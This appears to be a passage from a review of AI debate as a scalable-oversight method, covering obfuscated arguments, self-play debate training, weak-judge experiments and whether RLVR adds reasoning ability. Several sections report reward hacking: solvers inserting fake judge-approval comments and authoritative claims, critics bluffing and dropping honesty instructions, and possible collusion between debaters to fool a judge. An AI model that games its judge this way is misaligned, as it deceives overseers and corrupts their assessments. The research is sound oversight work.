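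Stricter rules can force a debater to answer, but they do not prevent *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build an argument from so many steps that the opponent knows one must be wrong but cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether a large number is prime.

Suppose a debater falsely claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. To support this, it divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal any factors. To identify a range that contains one, the opponent would have to factor the number, which may be impossible in practice. If the judge sides with the dishonest debater, training will reward this kind of argument.

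In their solution, the first debater, the "prover", still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The second, the "estimator", no longer has to point to a false one and instead gives the probability that each is true. In the example, the estimator could give every range the same small chance of containing a factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factors are either will struggle to show that these estimates are wrong.

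According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The general problem of obfuscated arguments remains open, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists solving it among the requirements for a debate-based safety argument.

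### Stories the judge cannot read

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. In an earlier attempt, a researcher trained Anthropic's Claude on debates with one speech per side, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

The debates were about multiple-choice questions on short stories. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, whereas the 2018 proposal lets debaters choose their answers. Both debaters could read the whole story, which could be more than 10,000 tokens long. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debaters' speeches. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the invented ones, but debaters could still quote selectively.

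One question asked why a family was traveling together. One debater argued that they were missionaries who wanted to colonize new planets, and quoted a character who looked forward to having "all the babies we want". The other argued that they were traveling to make money, and quoted a grandfather who boasted of a hundred million dollars.

Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, and then a second speech after reading both. The judge read all four speeches, chose a winner and stated its confidence.

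The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Without further training, it was overconfident and tended to be too easily persuaded. When it was shown only one side's arguments, it agreed with that side 72% of the time, although that side was wrong in half the cases. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts with verdicts from human judges, then froze its weights.

### Learning from the judge's confidence

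The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first learned the format from debates by people and by GPT-4. The researchers then generated training data from debates between two copies of the model, using *branching rollouts*:

1. One debater writes two different opening speeches, and its opponent writes one.
2. The debate splits into two versions, one for each opening. In each version, the same debater writes two different second speeches.
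3. The judge reads the four complete debates and gives its confidence in that debater's side.
4. Each second speech is scored by the judge's confidence in the debate that contains it. Each opening gets the average of the two debates that follow from it.

If the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that follow from opening X, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that follow from opening Y, then X scores an average of 0.7 and Y an average of 0.4. This gives one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches to compare.

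Ordinary DPO would use only the fact that X did better than Y. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by converting the two scores into a target probability that X is the better speech:

*P* = σ(γ(*r*ₓ − *r*ᵧ)), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here *r*ₓ and *r*ᵧ are the scores, and γ was 7 for debate. The scores differ by 0.3, so the target for X over Y is σ(7 × 0.3), or about 0.89. If they had differed by only 0.02, the target would have been about 0.53, which is almost no preference.

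The model has its own version of this probability,

*P*θ = σ(β(log[π(X)/π₀(X)] − log[π(Y)/π₀(Y)]))

where π is the probability the model now gives a speech, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls how strongly changes in these probabilities count. Training moves *P*θ towards *P*. Ordinary DPO in effect sets every target to 1, so it pushes just as hard on a pair the judge could barely separate. In a preliminary test, a model trained on the judge's confidence clearly beat one trained with ordinary DPO. A small extra term also made the better speech in each pair more likely.

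The researchers did this twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The second set came from debates between copies of the improved model, so this was self-play in the strict sense, though the opponent changed only once.

The reward did not depend on which answer was correct, so a debater assigned the wrong answer learned to defend it as persuasively as it could. Training still relied heavily on people, who wrote the questions and both answers and gave the verdicts used to train the judge.

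### Better debaters, more accurate verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues tested models from different stages of training on 433 new questions. In a tournament between these models, the estimated win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% before self-play training to 67% after. When each model debated a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over the same training. This gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

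Their baseline was *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had introduced this comparison for debates between people. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge has to decide whether to believe it. Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant to persuade the judge and tested it in three ways:

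| Method | What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | one side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | each side separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | both sides together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Averaging helps when the judge is too easily persuaded. Suppose the judge assigns 80% probability to answer A after A's consultant argues for it, and 70% to B after B's consultant does, which leaves 30% for A. In single consultancy, the judge accepts the consultant's answer both times and is wrong once. Ensembled consultancy averages the two probabilities for A, (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, and so chooses A.

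Training made the consultant more persuasive, raising the judge's agreement with it from 36% to about 50%, but the judge did not become more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated quotations from its first. Debaters, by contrast, nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story.

The debaters' skills also transferred better to another judge than the consultants' did. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's weaknesses. This is a form of reward hacking, and debating an opponent seems to have limited it.

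Debate's small lead over double consultancy came mostly from hard questions. A question counted as hard if the debating model, before self-play, chose to defend the wrong answer. The judge was right on 65.7% of these with debate and 62.0% with double consultancy. On easy questions, accuracy was almost equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%.

### Little sign that rebuttals helped

The 2018 proposal depends on debaters exposing each other's lies, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that this affected the judge's verdicts. In double consultancy, neither side sees the other's speeches, yet the judge was nearly as accurate as with debate. The judge was just as accurate when each side gave only one speech, with no chance to reply, as in longer debates.

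The debate about the traveling family may help explain this. In the second speeches, each debater accused the other of "a misinterpretation" of a character's words. This accusation does not help the judge because it works equally well in defense of a true answer or a false one.

The one-speech debates suggest that training against an opponent helps even when debaters can't respond to each other at test time. These debates are then identical to double consultancy. In both, the judge sees one speech from each side, written without reading the other's, so only the training differs. Before self-play, both kinds of model led to equally accurate verdicts. In the second half of training, the debaters led to more accurate verdicts at every stage, although the difference was no longer significant at the end.

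Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent makes tricks less rewarding. A confident claim with no evidence looks weaker beside a speech full of quotations, and a trick that works equally well for either side gives neither an advantage. This effect is useful but much weaker than the mechanism in the 2018 theory. A judge that needs quotations from a hidden story has a simpler problem than one that cannot follow the reasoning, so the result may not extend to harder subjects.

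### Debates between untrained debaters

Other experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge when the debaters have not been trained to win. Debate did not help in early tests with people, but Michael and colleagues found a benefit when debates could run longer and the judge could ask questions.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models and the same hidden stories. They strengthened the debaters by sampling several speeches and keeping the most persuasive one, and verdicts became more accurate as the debaters improved. But their consultancy baseline was weak, because the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Consultants were wrong half the time, so the judge's accuracy with them could not have been above 60%.

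*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's advantage on the stories may therefore come from giving the judge evidence it could not otherwise see.

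In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps even when no information is hidden. A solver answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, played by the same model, decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges the answer. Their June 2026 paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems.

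The table gives their results on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones:

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Answer and defense | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
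| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

A single critique gave large gains in the first three rows, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Further replies made almost no difference, as in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. In mathematics, letting the solver defend its answer made every judge worse. Debate did better there than a one-sided defense, but only the larger Qwen pairing clearly did better than a judge who saw only the answer.

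Elasky and colleagues conclude from the coding and logic results that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two coding pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. This pattern is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule.

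A judge that benefits from debate may still rely too heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly the share of cases it labeled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge often just approves the critic's verdict.

Julian Michael, a co-author of the Arnesen study, objected that this setup is closer to an elaborate grader than to a debate, because the critic can agree. He also worried that macro-F1 might favor debate. The researchers accepted the first point and addressed the second by recalculating the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers. Debate still beat a one-sided defense by 13 to 14 points in the first three rows.

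Results with model judges may not apply to people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. People corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker models did not. An experiment with a weak model as judge could therefore underestimate how much debate would help a person.

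### When both debaters know the same things

Self-play gives a debater an evenly matched opponent, but that opponent is a copy with the same knowledge and gaps. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues that this shared knowledge removes the advantage of debate. In Young's model, each debater's knowledge covers some directions in a space of possible answers, and the ideal answer is a vector of length 1. A debater's best score is the length of that vector's projection onto the directions its knowledge covers.

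If *K* is the better debater's score and η is the length of the part that only the other debater can add, Pythagoras's theorem gives their combined score as √(*K*² + η²). The advantage of debate is therefore

Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*

If *K* is 0.8, debate adds only about 0.006 when η is 0.1, but 0.2 when η is 0.6. For two copies of the same model, η is 0 and debate adds nothing, so a single model trained on the judge's score, as in RLAIF, would do equally well.

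Young assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly, and who would therefore not need debate. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy even though both debaters had read the same story, because debate gave the judge better access to what the debaters already knew.

Young's objection is stronger when both debaters share a mistake, because neither will point it out to the judge. Young also cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Using debaters trained on different data, such as one that specializes in medicine and one in law, would help, but they would no longer be copies of each other.

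Debaters with different knowledge may still fail to combine it if winning matters too much. In another of Young's examples, two debaters produce an answer worth *R* if they share what they know, or *P* if each argues only for its own position, which also earns each a bonus λ. Sharing is worthwhile only if λ is less than *R* − *P*.

If *R* is 0.9 and *P* is 0.6, a bonus of 0.2 is harmless, because sharing earns 0.9 and competing earns 0.8. With a bonus of 0.4, competing earns 1.0, so both debaters compete and the answer is worth only 0.6. Cooperation may sometimes work better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to locate the source of their disagreement. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

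## Debate as the reward in mathematics training

Arnesen and colleagues asked whether training the debaters in the story debates makes the judge more accurate. A company that uses debate to train its models would care more about what the debaters learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that used debate to train a model on mathematics problems and measured whether its answers improved.

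Debate was compared with ordinary RLAIF, in which a judge model reads each answer without an opposing argument. Any judge makes mistakes, and a solver that trains against the same judge for long enough tends to find them. Weak test suites cause a similar problem, but a judge can also be swayed by a confident tone.

### One model in two roles

The solver and the critic are the same model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions for each role. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen. A debate has four steps:

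1. The solver reads a problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, independently.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

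The solver and critic reason in private before they write, and only the finished text reaches the other player and the judge. A critique over the length limit loses reward in proportion to the excess.

The solver chooses its own answer, as in the 2018 proposal, so it is never assigned a wrong one to defend. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and have known answers, but debate training never uses those answers. The researchers used them to measure accuracy and, in one comparison run, to train the same model with RLVR. That run shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve.

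On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. This imitates a situation the researchers expect to become common, in which one generation of models judges the next.

The system trains both roles at once by picking one turn at random for each problem. It writes everything before that turn once, samples several versions of the turn, and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. The model learns only from those versions, so about half of the training goes to solutions and half to critiques.

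In a blog post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters once training ends, since users would see that answer and no debate. The critic may even lie, as long as the solver improves. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts, but a prosecutor would be a closer comparison because this critic always attacks.

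### A score for the judge

The solver's reward may rise because the solver is solving more problems or only because it is getting better at winning votes. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers. The MCC combines the numbers of right answers the judge accepts (TP), wrong answers it rejects (TN), wrong answers it accepts (FP) and right answers it rejects (FN).

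MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The result is 1 if every verdict is correct, about 0 if the judge does no better than chance, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

Suppose the solver gives 100 answers and 70 are right. The judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so the MCC is

(60 × 20 − 10 × 10) / √(70 × 70 × 30 × 30) = 1,100 / 2,100 ≈ 0.52

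Suppose the solver learns to sound more convincing without solving more problems, and the judge now accepts all 70 right answers and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The solver's share of the votes rises from 70% to 95%, while the MCC drops to about 0.35. The share of correct verdicts falls only from 80% to 75%, which understates the damage because most of the answers were right anyway.

The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. Like RLVR, this measure counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, which makes the judge's task harder. Even after finding a faulty step, the judge has to work out the answer itself to check whether the solver's answer is right.

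### Accuracy with and without a critic

The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on the validation problems:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Before rounding, debate was 2.11 points above the judge alone and RLVR was 4.67 points above it, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

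That percentage is very uncertain. The RLVR figure comes from a single run. If its true value were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. If debate's peak were instead 73.7%, the lower end of its own interval, debate would have recovered about 23%.

Only three runs used the judge alone and four used debate, and the debate runs had different word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although the answers to a hard problem tend to all be wrong.

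The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy soon began to fall while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training, and the judge's MCC took much longer to decline.

Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires known answers, and anyone who has those doesn't need a judge. Without known answers, a method that stays at its best level is more useful than one that peaks slightly higher and then declines.

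Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver learned to exploit the judge in every judge-only setup they tried. It adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Most often, it added comments written as if by a satisfied judge or a defeated critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

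In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile, in that order, at various times during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The solver must find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver saw that any of the letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 next, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

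But letter 9 might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, or it might already have been typed before lunch. If *k* of the first seven letters are still untyped, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over every possible pile gives 704. The solver followed its mistake with many approving remarks, and the judge accepted its wrong answer of 128.

The debate-trained solver still took shortcuts late in training, but it did not add this kind of commentary. Its critic could also be useful. When the solver answered a problem about the smallest possible value of a product with a value that no permitted numbers can produce, the critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solver. On another problem, the critic objected to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

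Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the solver exploited the judge even faster. Making the solver write short, numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper, perhaps because the solver had to put effort into the format.

Debate's stability could come partly from slower training. The researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of the training went to solutions. They do not report a judge-only run at the lower rate, which would have been a useful control.

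Slower training probably does not explain everything. A steady win rate between current copies could mean that both are improving or that neither is, so the researchers also matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Against a fixed critic, the solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and showed no consistent improvement after that. In a slow version of the judge-only run, the solver should instead win more and more votes as its accuracy falls.

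These experiments used problems with definite answers, but the researchers mainly want debate for tasks without them, such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents. A judge may find it harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on those tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring progress on them with a stronger judge that takes no part in training.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

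The standard judge could often work out the answer itself. To see what happened when it couldn't, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

The solver exploited this weakened judge much faster. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy came close to its level under the standard judge with a critique alone.

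The reply brought no benefit with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, so such replies may be useful mainly when the judge cannot check the work itself.

The content of these debates was less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver responded with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the solver replied. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to examine a derivative without naming an error. The solver explained why the derivative was correct, and the judge correctly accepted the answer.

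### Players with instructions to mislead

The researchers also tried telling the solver to give a convincing wrong answer. Early in training it did so, though not always skillfully. At one point it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it.

Accuracy started much lower than usual but rose during training to a similar peak, apparently because correct solutions won votes more easily than deceptive ones. With the standard judge, training with debate then remained more stable than training with the judge alone, as it had with normal instructions.

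Instructing the critic to argue for whichever verdict was wrong had a more lasting effect. With the weakened judge, the critic kept reporting nonexistent errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

Kenton and colleagues describe this as a fairly mild test. An instruction to give wrong answers conflicts directly with the reward, so training can gradually remove its effect. Deceptive habits from earlier training might be harder to remove. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two copies of an already deceptive model could cooperate to fool the judge. They would therefore start using debate before the model is inclined to do this, and rely on the competition to prevent that inclination from developing.

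### Critics that overpower the judge

During training, the critic also largely stopped following its instructions to be honest. The default prompt told it to put truth first and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end, since each vote for the solver reduces the critic's reward. A second prompt, which told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct, led to the same behavior.

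Late in training, the critic had two main approaches. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also objected to the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, but these objections won a few votes and seldom a majority.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The solver's accuracy collapsed, as one would expect, since a solver that loses every time has nothing to learn from.

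The word limits restored the balance, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated again. Some errors also take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The order of play also favors the critic because, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out, the critic can fit its attack to the solution it sees, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

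The critic was able to recognize mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used known answers to reward the critic. It learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but improved very slowly when it had to lead the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or too reluctant to change its mind, and in either case a better critic alone would not have fixed the problem.

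Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The solver's accuracy improved in that experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse.

That combination is possible because the solver learns from differences in reward. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Most right answers are rejected, but a right answer still gets three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Under the rule for noisy verifiers, *J* is 1 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.2. For a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, *J* is only 0.1, so the solver would learn less from it than from the judge that rejects most right answers, at least if that judge's errors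 are random.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the worse verdicts partly to the choice of problems. The other experiment used easier problems, most of which its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this led Wells and colleagues to cap the model's reasoning at 768 tokens, to leave it room to improve. DeepMind's experiment used harder problems and no such cap, so both roles had more real mathematics to learn. This may well be part of the explanation, but DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge until the researchers limited how much it could write, so the word limit could matter as much as the difficulty of the problems.

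### Does the critic have to train too?

In preliminary runs of debate training, Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver, which is more complicated and takes more compute than training the solver alone. They give no figures for these runs.

By contrast, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found in 2026 that adding a critic helped but making the critic stronger brought no measurable gain.

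The group generated many answers and gave more weight to those the judge preferred, as a cheaper substitute for training a model. Training would push the solver in roughly the same direction. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took more than 52,000 calls to the model and cost about $500. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, read the exchanges and estimated the probability that each solution was right.

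*Best-of-n* selection draws *n* of the *N* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps the solution ranked *i*, counting up from the worst, is

(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 1, each has a 2% chance of being chosen. With *n* = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance, and the top five together have a 65% chance. A larger *n* acts like stronger training. Critiques are chosen the same way, except that the favored ones are those that leave the solver with a low score. The researchers could strengthen either role without changing the other.

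The 28 questions came from programming contests, visual puzzles and Lean proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, so even this mild pressure produced reward hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Adding a critic stopped the decline on the programming questions and also helped on the proofs. Adding replies brought a further gain on the programming questions and the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. The group also compared debate with giving the solver the same number of tokens for extra reasoning. Debate worked better on the programming questions and the puzzles but worse on the proofs.

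On average, strengthening the critic made almost no difference on any of the three. But stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually because they found a case where the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find a real counterexample, and selecting for persuasive critiques made the results worse.

One of the questions where it helped was to find the average number of steps a random walk starting at the center of a star-shaped network takes to visit every point. The solver had guessed a formula from the sample answer. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to an arm, one step back and then three more on average to reach the other arm.

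A weak critique also got 6 for this case. It argued that the formula was almost certainly wrong but found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique got 4, presented this as a counterexample, and brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The verdict was correct because the formula does fail in this case, but the stronger critique's arithmetic was also wrong.

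A follow-up analysis by Arcadia Alignment helps explain the overall result. More critiques can improve the reward either by averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques or by picking out the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming questions with replies. A single critique is an unreliable test of a solution, and averaging reduces the effect of bad critiques.

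Arcadia Alignment scored each solution by averaging over 50 critiques, even with the critic at its weakest setting, while DeepMind's main training method uses one critique per sampled solution. If DeepMind's frozen-critic runs also used one, their rewards would have been much noisier than Arcadia Alignment's.

The critics may also have differed in how much they could tell the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics did not help judges that were already as good as the critics at spotting wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model than the judge it argued to, whereas DeepMind's untrained solver was slightly worse at the problems than its judge. Kenton and colleagues do not identify the frozen critics they used.

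The critic's instructions could also matter. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede. DeepMind's default prompt allowed concessions, and its critic conceded often before training changed its behavior. A frozen critic with that prompt would have kept conceding, including on some wrong solutions.

The largest difference is probably that a solver in reinforcement learning can discover a trick on one problem and use it on thousands of others. Best-of-*n* selection can only choose among the answers that an unchanged model already writes for each question. Kenton and colleagues found that such tricks spread easily. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, RLVR's gains carried over to new problems much less well, while gains in persuading the judge suffered less. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

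A frozen critic would presumably have fixed weaknesses too, and in the RLAC experiments the solver soon found ways around such a critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot detect this behavior. It also used few questions, and its estimates became noisier as it strengthened the critic, so it could have missed a small benefit.

An untrained critic may be enough at first, if it is better than the judge at finding faults and the system averages several of its critiques. The case for training the critic gets stronger the more time the solver has to learn the critic's habits. A fair test would use reinforcement learning to train two solvers, one against a frozen critic and one against a critic that keeps learning, with the same starting model, instructions, word limit and number of critiques per solution. It would have to run well past the point where a solver trained with only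 a judge begins to decline.

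## Whether these methods add ability or bring out what was there

Most of the methods described so far raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. AlphaZero started from random weights, so it had no earlier ability to draw on. Language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human text, which makes it much harder to tell what self-generated practice has added.

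### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR adds ability. They compared models trained with RLVR to the same models before that training (the base models), giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If RLVR does add ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses no matter how many attempts it gets.

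Training rarely added new ability. Trained models did far better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern was similar in mathematics, programming and visual problems.

The table follows Qwen2.5-7B as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
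|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept improving on the training problems but gained only about three points on new ones, while its pass@256 on new problems fell by more than four points. Pass@256 had fallen very little early in training. Three of the six training algorithms the researchers compared scored slightly above the base model in pass@256 on new problems. The evidence that RLVR failed to widen the range of solvable problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always narrows that range.

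On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, and it missed four that the starting model had solved.

By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, produced a model that scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that pass@k can detect new ability when a model gains it.

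Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR differs from AlphaZero's training because there are vastly more possible sentences than Go moves. A language model finds correct answers only because its earlier training guides it towards sensible text. Attempts far from such text are usually nonsense and receive no reward, so the model has little chance to discover an unfamiliar method.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

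Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Averaged over the two problems, pass@k changes as follows:

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

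The trained model is almost three times as good with one attempt, but no number of further attempts will help it with B.

GRPO can cause this even though it never penalizes a correct solution to B. When the model makes a group of eight attempts at B, there is about an 85% chance that all eight fail, in which case the group has no effect on training. Successes on A and similar problems strengthen whatever approach works there, so if B needs a different approach, the model may stop trying it. But a single lucky success in a group of eight gets a lot of credit, and the model could start learning to solve B reliably from it.

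*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that RLVR helps when a model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the model produces the correct answer only rarely. Its remedy protects problems with rare correct answers during training. Most of the benefit came from keeping problems the base model could already solve.

Whether such losses matter depends on how people use the model. The trained model is better for someone who asks a question once, but a system that can test many answers benefits from rare successes. AlphaCode's solve rate, for example, kept rising with the number of samples.

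### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k can also make a base model look better than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution in five of six clear cases, and in 24 of 25 harder-than-usual school problems. These checks suggest that guessing does not explain the whole result, but six AIME problems is a very small sample.

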